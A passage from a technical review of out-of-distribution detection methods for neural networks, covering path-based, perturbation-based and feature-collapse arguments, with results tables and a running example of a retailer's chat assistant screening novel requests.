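They use this score to supplement a final-layer detector. They remove the part of $D$ that the final-layer score already predicts, then add 30% of the rest to the final-layer score. They tested the combination on 38 networks and four image benchmarks, 152 cases in total. The table gives the average FPR95 (lower is better) before and after adding the path. X-Mahalanobis is a version of the Mahalanobis distance that already uses several layers.

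| Original score | Near novelty | Far novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9% → 40.8% | 24.8% → 19.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6% → 38.0% | 24.1% → 13.7% |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 51.9% → 46.6% | 29.2% → 18.5% |
| X-Mahalanobis | 46.2% → 45.5% | 22.4% → 18.6% |

Adding the path score to Mahalanobis++ reduced the overall error in 131 of the 152 cases. Adding random scores instead made results slightly worse, so the improvement did not come just from combining two scores. This is the best evidence so far that the path contains information that strong final-layer detectors miss.

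The path helped more with far novelty than with near novelty for every detector. This fits the original argument less well. If the path mattered mainly because different inputs end at similar final vectors, it should help most with near novelty, where final vectors are hardest to separate. De la Jara and colleagues explain that the network often confidently assigns a near-novel image to a known class, and the image then follows that class's usual path.

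The order of the layers also seems to matter less than the word "path" suggests. De la Jara and colleagues found that earlier vectors were easier to predict from later ones than the reverse, and that putting the layers in a different fixed order made little difference. Prediction was worse in all 16 tests when they paired one image's vector with another's, so it does matter that the vectors come from the same image. The method therefore seems to check whether an image's vectors at different layers fit together, and may not depend on their order.

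### What each method needs

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, which rules out most models available only through a paid service. They also need a calibration set to choose a threshold. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | Reference data for the score | What it reads | Needs the model's written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional data | Labelled known inputs | Several layers and the class probabilities | No |
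| BLOOD | None | The weights and at least one layer | No |
| TV score | Known inputs and the model's answers | All layers | Yes |
| D2HScore | None, apart from rescaling | All layers and the attention weights | Yes |
| Layer-by-class grids | Labelled known inputs | Several layers and their weights | No |
| Path prediction | Labelled known inputs | All layers | No |

Reading extra layers takes little computation. In De la Jara and colleagues' tests, path prediction added about a third of a millisecond per image. Generating an answer takes much more, and a detector that uses the answer can't flag an input until the model has produced it.

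That delay rules out the TV score and D2HScore as published, because the retailer wants to reject a medical question before the assistant answers it. To use the three methods that rely on labels, the retailer would have to sort past requests into classes such as returns and late parcels. BLOOD's score can be computed without labels, but the explanation for why it works depends on fine-tuning, and a general language model has had no training that would make its layers smoother for questions about orders than for medical ones. The retailer could fine-tune a small classifier on labelled requests and apply BLOOD to that. Those labels would also let it compute a Mahalanobis distance, which did better than BLOOD in nearly all of Jelenić and colleagues' tests.

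## The view that novelty shows in the response to a small disturbance

Disturbance-based detectors change an input slightly and treat a large response as a sign of novelty. For example, a classifier might give two images the same confidence, 0.9, but a barely visible change to each image would lower the first confidence to 0.88 and the second to 0.5. A detector that uses only the original outputs would treat the images alike, although the second prediction is much less stable.

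A classifier sees many slightly different examples of each class during training and learns to give them all the same answer, so its output should change little around known inputs. Training does not require the same stability elsewhere. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument precise for adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images. Let $L$ be the average loss on known images after each has received the most harmful alteration allowed. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so the average confidence in the correct class after these alterations is at least $e^{-L}$. For a loss of 0.2, that average is at least about 0.82.

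This guarantee of stability applies only to known inputs, so a novel image that strongly resembles a known class could be just as stable as a real member of that class. The evidence that novel images are less stable comes from experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which the same disturbance usually changed the model's confidence more for novel images than for known ones, even without adversarial training.

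A detector can disturb the input, an internal vector or the network itself. Disturbing the input tests every layer, but it suits images better than text because a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. Disturbing an internal vector avoids that problem but tests only the layers that follow. Switching off parts of the network tests how many parts the answer depends on.

### The lowest confidence near an image

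Chen and colleagues' detector, PRO, starts from an existing confidence score $g$ and looks for its lowest value near the image:

$$g^*(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} g(x+\delta)$$

The condition under the minimum lets each pixel value change by at most $\epsilon$. PRO cannot check every such change, so it takes $K$ steps. At each step, it computes the gradient of $g$ with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the confidence. It then keeps the lowest score found. If one image scores 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 and another scores 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, PRO gives them different final scores, 0.88 and 0.55.

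ODIN, the early detector, disturbs images in the opposite direction, to raise the model's confidence in its predictions. Chen and colleagues argue that this produces false confidence on near-novel images, while confidence on known images is often already close to the maximum and can rise only slightly.

They tested PRO with CIFAR-10 as the known data, on an ordinary classifier and one that does unusually well on corrupted images. The table gives the average AUROC over six collections of novel images. GEN is a confidence score that uses several class probabilities instead of only the highest.

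| Score | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| ODIN | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| GEN | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PRO with top softmax probability | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PRO with GEN | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ViM | 0.92 | 0.88 |

On the robust classifier, PRO with GEN beat both methods that use stored information about known images, but on the ordinary classifier it only matched them. PRO barely improved the AUROC of the top softmax probability. It improved that score's FPR95 more, from 37% to 31% on the ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues don't say which class is positive in their definition of FPR95.

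Part of the reason may be that the softmax function makes the confidence less sensitive to changes in the raw scores when the confidence is high. With raw scores of 6, 1 and 0, lowering the top score by 1 reduces the confidence from 0.99 to 0.98. With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the same change reduces it from 0.67 to 0.42. Low-confidence inputs therefore look fragile even if the network's raw scores are equally stable for all inputs, and in that case the response to the disturbance adds no information beyond the original confidence.

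PRO also works less well at larger scale. On ImageNet with a standard classifier, it raised the near-novelty AUROC of the top softmax probability only from 0.760 to 0.769, and slightly lowered GEN's. Chen and colleagues found that the confidence of known images becomes less stable as the number of classes grows, which reduces the contrast PRO relies on. PRO can also fail on easy cases. Handwritten digits look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, yet with the ordinary classifier PRO lowered the softmax baseline's AUROC on them from 0.93 to 0.91.

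### How far the strongest activations shift

Regmi (2026), in *AdaSCALE*, disturbs the image as well but looks for the response in the network's final activations. The method first finds the 5% of pixel values with the least influence on the predicted class and shifts each by a fixed amount. It then runs the network on both versions of the image and adds up the changes in the strongest 1% of the original activations:

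$$Q = \sum_{j \in \text{top }1\%} \lvert a_j^{\epsilon} - a_j \rvert$$

Here $a_j$ is an activation for the original image and $a_j^\epsilon$ is the same activation for the disturbed one. If two strong activations go from 9 to 8.5 and from 7 to 7.2, they contribute 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Regmi expects known images to activate the network in a stable pattern, and novel images to produce high activations more arbitrarily.

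AdaSCALE doesn't use $Q$ as the novelty score. It uses it to adjust an earlier method called SCALE, which amplifies an image's activations before computing a confidence score from them. The amplification depends on

$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of activations above a cut-off}}$$

If the activations are 10, 6, 3 and 1, a cut-off that keeps the largest two gives $r = 20/16 = 1.25$, and one that keeps only the largest gives $r = 20/10 = 2$. SCALE sets the cut-off at the same percentile for every image. AdaSCALE sets a higher cut-off for images with stable activations, which amplifies them more and raises their confidence. It also adds a correction term, the sum of the strongest 5% of the disturbed activations, to keep $Q$ from having too much influence.

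Regmi's tests on ResNet-50, with ImageNet as the known data, help isolate what the disturbance contributes. The table gives AUROCs. The near group includes a third dataset, ImageNet-O, so its figures are not comparable with the usual near results.

| Score | Near novelty | Far novelty |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ alone | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| SCALE, fixed cut-off | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Cut-off set by the undisturbed activations | 0.76 | 0.96 |
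| Cut-off set by $Q$ | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Cut-off set by $Q$ and the correction term | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The full AdaSCALE method improves on SCALE by 4.8 points on near novelty, but a cut-off based on the undisturbed activations achieves 2.0 of those points without a second version of the image. The disturbance seems to add something beyond that, at least for near novelty. Across eight ImageNet classifiers, AdaSCALE averaged 0.805 on near novelty and 0.927 on far novelty, compared with 0.739 and 0.897 for the best competing methods.

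On its own, $Q$ detected far novelty less well than near novelty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the response is larger for stranger inputs. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the average $Q$ was 1.78 times as high for SSB-hard, a near-novelty dataset, as for known images, but only 1.14 times as high for iNaturalist, a far-novelty dataset.

*DUO* (2026) applies a related idea to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. It adds noise to an image, shifts the result a distance $\delta$ forward and backward along several random directions $v_j$, and measures the response at an internal layer $\phi$:

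$$r_j = \frac{\phi(x_t + \delta v_j) - \phi(x_t - \delta v_j)}{2\delta}$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image. Its novelty score comes from the directions in which these responses vary most, and it complements a separate score for how badly the model reconstructs the image.

### A disturbance that the network never processes

P-OCS, from Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, disturbs the final internal vector instead of the image. It subtracts the mean of the known vectors and splits the remainder into a part $m$ inside their main subspace and a leftover part $u$ outside it. It keeps $m$, multiplies $u$ by a random matrix $A$, and measures how far the vector moves:

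$$z = m + u, \qquad z' = m + Au, \qquad \lVert z' - z\rVert = \lVert (A - I)u\rVert$$

The method can repeat this step with new random matrices and add up the movements, although one step was enough in the published tests. Huang and colleagues describe a large total as a sign of instability.

However, the main part cancels out of the movement, so the score depends only on the leftover part. If $A$ multiplies that part by 1.2, a vector with a leftover length of 1 moves by 0.2 and one with a leftover length of 3 moves by 0.6, so the score ranks vectors in the same order as leftover length does.

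The published matrix is more complicated, but it has a similar effect. It is

$$A = \big[(1-\epsilon)I + \epsilon R\big]D$$

where $R$ is a random orthogonal matrix, which turns or reflects the vector without changing its length, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that stretches each direction by a random factor. Without the stretching, the squared movement is

$$\epsilon^2\lVert Ru - u\rVert^2 = \epsilon^2\big(2\lVert u\rVert^2 - 2\,u^\top Ru\big)$$

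The last term averages to zero because $R$ is as likely to send $u$ in one direction as in the opposite direction. The average squared movement is therefore $2\epsilon^2\lVert u\rVert^2$, a constant times the squared leftover length. Random stretching changes only the constant, as long as the stretch factors for all directions come from the same distribution.

P-OCS therefore measures a distance rather than the network's response, because the altered vector never goes back through the network. The random matrices only add noise to the leftover length, which ViM and similar detectors compute directly.

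Huang and colleagues compare P-OCS only with softmax confidence, an energy score and the Mahalanobis distance, each combined with a method that clips high activations. They don't compare it with the plain leftover length, which is the obvious test. P-OCS did best on skin images, where it reached a perfect AUROC of 1.00, and on ImageNet.

The closest result to the missing comparison is a row labelled "no dynamics" in the test of how many steps are needed. It gives an AUROC of 0.998 and an FPR95 of 42%, but the paper doesn't define the score behind it. Under the published formula, taking zero steps would give every input a score of zero, and so an AUROC of 0.5. The two reported figures are also incompatible. An FPR95 of 42% means that the true positive rate stays below 95% until the false positive rate reaches 42%. This removes at least 0.42 × 0.05 = 0.021 from the area under the curve, so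 the AUROC could be no higher than 0.979.

### Pushing a vector towards its predicted class

CAPS also changes an internal vector, but it passes the result through the rest of the network. Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, designed it for medical images. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each internal vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Ideally, each direction stands for a recognisable visual pattern, or concept. The method has three steps:

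1. For each class, find the 20 directions that are most active on average in its training images, add them together and rescale the sum to length one. This gives a concept vector $v_c$.
2. For a new image with predicted class $c$, add $\beta v_c$ to the final-layer vector $h$.
3. Measure how much the raw score of class $c$ rises:

$$\Delta f_c = f_c(h + \beta v_c) - f_c(h)$$

A large rise suggests novelty. This relies on layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard length just before the classifier's last calculation. Suppose the concept vector is (1, 0), normalisation gives every vector length one, and $\beta$ is 0.5. An image at (1, 0) already points along the concept, so it moves to (1.5, 0) and normalisation returns it to (1, 0). An image at (0, 1) moves to (0.5, 1), which normalisation turns into (0.45, 0.89). Its component along the concept has risen by 0.45, while the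 first image's hasn't changed.

For small $\beta$, Chhetri and colleagues derive an approximation that we can rewrite as

$$\Delta f_c \approx \frac{\beta}{\sigma}\left(w_c^\top \tilde v_c - \frac{f_c\, n^\top v_c}{d}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $d$ numbers in $h$, $n$ is the normalised vector, $w_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for the class, and $\tilde v_c$ is $v_c$ minus its average entry. Among images with the same predicted class, the result depends only on the undisturbed vector's spread, its class score and its alignment with the concept. CAPS measures a response, but so little of the network remains after the final layer that a detector could calculate that response without disturbing anything. The same disturbance at an earlier layer would test more of the network.

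Chhetri and colleagues tested vision transformers on three kinds of medical image and treated some conditions or tissue types in each as novel. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | Endoscopy | Retinal scans | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| ViM | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| CAPS | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

CAPS did best on retinal scans and tissue samples but did worse than both distance-based methods on endoscopy images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, it accepted 55% of the novel endoscopy images, compared with 41% for the Mahalanobis distance. Chhetri and colleagues attribute this to the small endoscopy training set, which had 2,400 images, while the other datasets each had more than 60,000. The endoscopy result also depended heavily on $\beta$ and on the number of directions per class.

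The concepts could make a flag easier to interpret. A clinician examined groups of images that strongly activated the same direction and found shared features, such as an anatomical opening or bile. The clinician also noticed that these features were missing from novel images that the classifier had confidently assigned to the class. This is a qualitative check by one expert, but a Mahalanobis distance provides no comparable aid to interpretation.

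### Switching off neurons

Polysemantic Dropout leaves both the input and its vectors alone at first and switches off neurons until the answer changes. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, expect a specialised language model to spread familiar knowledge over many neurons, so that it can lose several of them and still give the same answer. Their procedure at one layer is:

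1. Generate an answer and list the 30 most active neurons at its last token.
2. Switch off five of them and generate a new answer.
3. Ask a second language model whether the two answers mean the same thing.
4. If they do, switch off five more and repeat, up to all 30.

If the answer changes after $i$ of the layer's $N$ neurons are off, the novelty score is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{i}{N}$$

Gupta and colleagues repeat this at layers 7, 15 and 22. At each layer, they convert the score into a p-value based on the share of calibration inputs that score at least as high. They then average the three p-values. This conformal method is designed to limit false alarms.

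They tested one model specialised in eye medicine and another in mental health. The novel questions came from COVID-QA (free-form questions about COVID-19) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice questions from medical exams). The table gives AUROCs.

| Model and novel questions | Raw score, layer 7 | p-value, layer 7 | Three layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye medicine, COVID-QA | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
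| Eye medicine, MedMCQA | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Mental health, COVID-QA | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mental health, MedMCQA | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The jump from the first column to the second is puzzling, because converting a score to a p-value should preserve the order of the inputs and therefore the AUROC. With steps of five neurons, the raw score takes only six values, so a calibration set that contains all six gives each its own p-value, in the same order. Something else must differ between the two tests. They may treat questions whose answer never changed differently, but at layer 7 these made up only about 9% of the eye model's calibration questions. Until the jump is explained, the raw scores are the safer guide to how well dropout tolerance detects novel inputs, and for the eye model their AUROC is close to chance.

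The comparisons don't settle the question either, because every competing method in the test also uses dropout tolerance, and none uses distance or the model's confidence.

The score may partly reflect the format of a question. In a test on familiar eye questions, about 41% of those whose answers changed after at most 10 neurons were disturbed were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those that needed more than 30. This makes sense because switching from A to B changes the meaning at once, while a paragraph can lose a detail and still mean much the same thing. Format could also explain why the eye model's detector did better on MedMCQA than on COVID-QA. A familiar yes-or-no question to the retailer's assistant about a return might look more novel than an open question about medicine.

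### The cost and size of a disturbance

The methods differ greatly in how much work they add:

| Method | What it disturbs | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|
| PRO | All pixels | Up to seven steps, each with a gradient and another forward pass |
| AdaSCALE | 5% of pixel values | A second forward pass, and a gradient to choose the pixels |
| P-OCS | Final vector | Matrix multiplications only |
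| CAPS | Final-layer vector | The last normalisation and classifier head |
| Polysemantic Dropout | Neurons in three layers | Up to 18 more answers, each with a comparison by another model |

Regmi reports that AdaSCALE takes 2.91 times as long as SCALE, or 1.56 times as long if it picks pixels at random, which works almost as well. CAPS takes little compute to run but requires a trained sparse autoencoder. Polysemantic Dropout, like the TV score, requires the model's answer first, so the retailer can't use it.

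The disturbance must also be large enough to have a noticeable effect but small enough to leave known inputs stable. Chen and colleagues found that large steps raised the confidence of many novel images, although the steps were supposed to lower it. PRO's best step size ranged from 0.00001 to 0.001 across scores and collections. AdaSCALE depended much less on the size of the disturbance, with a near-novelty AUROC on ResNet-50 of 0.775, 0.790 and 0.770 for disturbances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0.

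Both methods are tuned by searching for the settings that best detect novel inputs in validation data, so an operator needs some novel examples to tune them the same way. An operator without any could use published settings, but Chen and colleagues warn that the best values may differ between models.

### Whether the response adds anything

Disturbing an input is worth the extra computation only if the response contains information that a simpler score lacks. Kalita and Singh (2026) examined this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* for the related task of finding images that a classifier has mislabelled. They applied six mild changes to each image, including a small rotation, blur and added noise, and scored it by how often it kept its label and how little the classifier's confidence changed.

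They also proved a simple limit on when a label can change. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest raw scores, and $\Delta$ the vector of changes in all the raw scores. For another class to overtake the top one, the top score's fall and the other's rise must add up to at least $\gamma$. The shortest change that achieves this splits the gap equally between them, so

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

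An image with a gap of 5 keeps its label unless the raw scores move by at least 3.5. The original output already contains the gap, so a disturbance can add information only if the size of the movement differs between right and wrong predictions with the same gap. On clean images the size barely differed, and among images with similar gaps it identified errors with an AUROC of 0.515.

Across 201 evaluations, the consistency score performed worse on average than the top softmax probability in every family of models, and in one family it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. It helped when something had made the classifier's confidence misleading. For example, it distinguished images altered by a standard attack from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the softmax probability.

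An attacker can also target the detector itself. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) finds that PRO and ODIN each resist manipulation in one direction but not the other. For PRO, this may come from its search for low confidence values near the input. If an attacker raises a novel image's confidence at one point, PRO may still find a low value nearby. But if the attacker lowers a known image's confidence, PRO keeps that low value and raises a false alarm.

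*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports the closest independent test for novelty itself. The detector it studies switches off attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. It runs the model once normally and 25 times with different heads off. It then uses 77 numbers to summarise how the final vector moves, and computes the Mahalanobis distance of this summary from those of known inputs. Balachandran compared this detector with distances computed from only the final vector of the normal run, which need one run instead of 26. The table gives AUROCs for scanned documents, where each test left one type of document out of both training and the reference set.

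| Novel document type | Responses to 25 disturbances | Mahalanobis, one run | k-nearest neighbours, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| CV | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Form | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Scientific | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The single-run Mahalanobis distance performed best on three of the four types. Across 19 settings with three model architectures and seven datasets, the disturbances did not meaningfully improve detection. Yet the responses did contain a signal. A linear classifier that Balachandran fitted to the same 77 numbers, using labelled examples of both known and novel inputs, separated the two with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. The detectors had been fitted only to known inputs, which was not enough to identify which differences in the responses indicated novelty.

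## The view that internal features cannot settle whether an input is novel

Sceptics think Balachandran's result reflects a general limit, because a detector fitted only to known inputs cannot learn which differences matter. They also argue that even labelled examples would not help with some inputs, because the model has already discarded the information that distinguishes them from known ones.

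### Two inputs with one representation

Suppose a classifier learns to tell red circles from blue circles. Colour is enough for this, so the network might reduce each input to a single number $z$, equal to 1 for red and −1 for blue. A red triangle also gets a $z$ of 1. Any score computed from $z$ is the same for the triangle as for a red circle, so no threshold can flag one without the other. With red circles as the known inputs and red triangles as the novel ones, the AUROC is 0.5, counting ties as half. A green circle, however, might get a $z$ of 0, which a detector could flag.

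In practice the overlap may be only partial. Suppose 90% of novel inputs get vectors distributed exactly like those of known inputs, and the other 10% get clearly different ones. A detector with a false alarm rate of 5% flags 5% of the first group and at most all of the second. Its detection rate therefore cannot exceed 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, whatever formula it uses to compute the score.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this problem feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. They explain it with inputs made of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Apart from occasional noise, the label depends only on whether $x_1$ is positive, so the best classifier ignores $x_2$. If the input (1, 1000) arrives, a network that has dropped $x_2$ treats it as ordinary. Whether that is a mistake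 depends on what $x_2$ means, even though the training labels are the same either way. If $x_2$ is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know that it is abnormal, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it.

The risk may be greatest when all the training images share a context, such as one type of medical scanner. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) points out that features marking an image as a scan are then the same for every class, so preserving them does not lower the usual classification loss. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that the representation loses all information about the shared context. However, the proof assumes that training finds an ideally compressed representation, which keeps only what the labels require, and ordinary training may leave unneeded features in place.

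Poor detection therefore doesn't prove collapse. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained skin-lesion classifiers on images without ink marks and then tested detectors on images with them. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. The network still represented colour differences, but mainly along directions in which the known images already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight.

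Neural collapse is a different phenomenon with a similar name. Late in training, the vectors of all known images in a class can converge towards a single point. With ten classes and vectors of 512 numbers, the class means then span only nine directions, and known images don't vary in the other 503. That could help a detector, because a novel image with any component in those 503 directions would stand out. It hurts detection if the network also gives novel images no component there, which *Beyond the Class Subspace* predicts when the context changes.

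### Keeping the information

One reply is that earlier layers keep more information about the input. The pixels of a red triangle differ from those of a red circle, and the first layers probably still represent the edges. This answers the argument when the collapse happens late in the network. De la Jara and colleagues got better results by reading several layers, which suggests that the collapse often does happen late. But *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that intermediate layers can collapse too. Early layers also preserve differences in position and lighting that the operator may not care about, and the detector has to separate these from the differences that matter.

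Another reply is to train the network so that it cannot collapse. The requirement is that distances between vectors stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If $L_1$ is above zero, two different inputs cannot share a vector. A common way to keep it above zero is to combine residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual layer adds a correction $g(z)$ to its input $z$, and spectral normalisation limits how far $g$ can stretch the difference between two inputs. If two inputs are a distance of 1 apart and $g$ maps them to points at most $\alpha$ apart, with $\alpha$ below 1, the layer's outputs are at least $1-\alpha$ apart.

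That guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each layer could halve a difference, so ten layers could reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. The vectors would still be distinct, but a detector might fail to distinguish them.

In experiments, the constraint has coincided with large improvements. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests classifiers that end in a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the novel data, one classifier had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint, even though it labelled 93.6% of known images correctly. With the constraint, the AUROC was 0.959. The comparison also changed the architecture, from VGG-19 to a wide residual network, so the constraint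 may not account for all of the improvement. A second type of Gaussian process reached 0.876 on VGG-19 without any constraint, which suggests that severe collapse is not inevitable.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such constraints reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) shows that residual networks approximately preserve distances for the low-frequency part of an image, roughly what remains after blurring, but differences in fine texture could still disappear.

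The training method also matters. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) penalised the network's gradient, but admitted that collapse should still be mathematically possible. When *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) tried their method on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, training failed to produce a reasonable model until spectral normalisation replaced the penalty. SNGP, a method from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), also uses spectral normalisation, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods.

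Distance-preserving training addresses the collapse argument directly, but it requires the operator to retrain the model, which the retailer with a bought-in chat assistant cannot do. Distance between inputs is also a crude measure of difference in meaning, since moving a red circle across the picture can change more pixels than turning it into a triangle. Training without labels has limits too. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that no single detector trained this way can work for all data. For example, a network trained without labels might retain an object's colour rather than its shape, even when the operator's classes depend on shape.

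### Unusual, uncertain or from somewhere else

Even if a model's features keep the information needed to detect novel inputs, a score can fail by measuring the wrong thing. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is true of both main families of score. Distance in feature space measures whether an input's vector is unusual, and softmax confidence measures how sure the classifier is about which known label fits. A known input can have an unusual vector or an ambiguous label, so either score can wrongly mark it as novel. Softmax confidence can also miss novel inputs, because a classifier of cats and dogs can be certain that an aeroplane is a dog.

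The quantity an operator wants is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. If $p$ is the density of known inputs, $q$ the density of novel ones and $\pi$ the share of novel inputs, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{novel}\mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

Known data provide information about $p$ but none about $q$ or $\pi$.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers. Known values are normally distributed around 0 and novel values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known data scores each value by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Using the value itself as the score gives 0.92, although −5 then counts as completely ordinary. Choosing this score requires knowing that novel values tend to be higher. If they were centred on −2 instead, using the value itself would give 0.08, while distance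 from 0 would still give 0.86. Distance is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know where novel inputs will appear, even though it is rarely the best one in hindsight.

They looked for the same problems in real networks. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Its feature vectors for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

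For larger models, they estimated how much information the final vector contains by training a linear classifier on labelled examples of both known and novel vectors. They call this classifier an oracle, since a real detector has no such examples, and call its remaining error irreducible. With ImageNet as the known data and ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes, as the novel data, the oracle made errors. Its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect even for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data.

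"Irreducible" is too strong for this, because the oracle is linear and reads only the last layer. If known vectors form a ring around novel ones, for example, no linear classifier can separate the two groups, but nearest-neighbour distance can. The oracle's error shows that the novel images are hard to separate from known ones, but it does not prove that their vectors coincide.

Li and colleagues also studied information that is present in the features but hard to use. They recomputed the Mahalanobis distance with only the main directions of variation, and used the novel images to choose how many to keep. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. The directions that best revealed one collection of novel images made detection worse on others, so an operator could not choose them in advance. For the two vision transformers, poor choice of directions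 explained nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the best achievable result.

Balachandran found a similar gap in text. When one newsgroup about Mac hardware was novel, detectors fitted to known posts had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.88. But some apparent failures come from the reference data. One detector had an AUROC of 0.33 on scanned memos because its reference data included memos, so classifying them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.91.

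Confidence did no better in Li and colleagues' tests. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the classifier is unsure of the label even though the image is known. Confidence separated these photographs from the novel images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models and three novel collections, a threshold on the top softmax probability that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 66.5% of novel ones on average.

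They report a similar failure for BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same setting, it accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, which is based on image captions, and between 83% and 88% of pairs from QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles. The SNLI figure is weaker evidence than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so its sentence pairs are not novel under the label rule.

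One common remedy, teaching a classifier to be unsure about examples of novel images, improved detection on most collections but cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. Another, adding an "other" class, helped only when that class's training examples resembled the novel inputs that came later. With keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as "other", the classifier recognised bottles and cans as novel but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

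### What an imperfect alarm is worth

An unusual vector can be evidence that an input is novel, just as a fever is evidence of infection even though a thermometer measures only temperature. Suppose the retailer's detector performed as well on requests as Mahalanobis++ did on images, catching about 65% of novel inputs with a false alarm rate of 5%. If 10 requests in 1,000 are novel, it would flag about 56 requests, including about 6.5 of the 10 novel ones. Checking the flagged requests is worthwhile if an unchecked answer to a novel request costs more than about nine times as much as a check.

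This reply changes the goal from estimating the probability of novelty, which the score does not measure, to reducing harm on inputs that might plausibly arrive. That is a sensible standard for an operator, but a detector can meet it on medical questions and fail it on legal ones. The standard also gives no protection against complete collapse, where novel and known requests have identically distributed vectors. A 5% false alarm rate would then mean a 5% detection rate, so the detector would catch one novel request for every 2,000 requests it screened.

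An operator who can say which novel inputs are plausible can also collect examples of them. Those examples provide some of the missing information about $q$ and could help the operator choose a layer or a set of directions. The detector then no longer relies on known data alone, as it does in the setting Li and colleagues criticise.

### When detection can be learned at all

The most general argument does not depend on neural networks or on any particular score. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) consider an algorithm that uses labelled known inputs to choose a rule for classifying known inputs and flagging novel ones. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error achievable by any available rule. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of known and novel distributions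 in a permitted collection.

With $\alpha$ for the share of novel inputs, the error is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{known}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{novel}}$$

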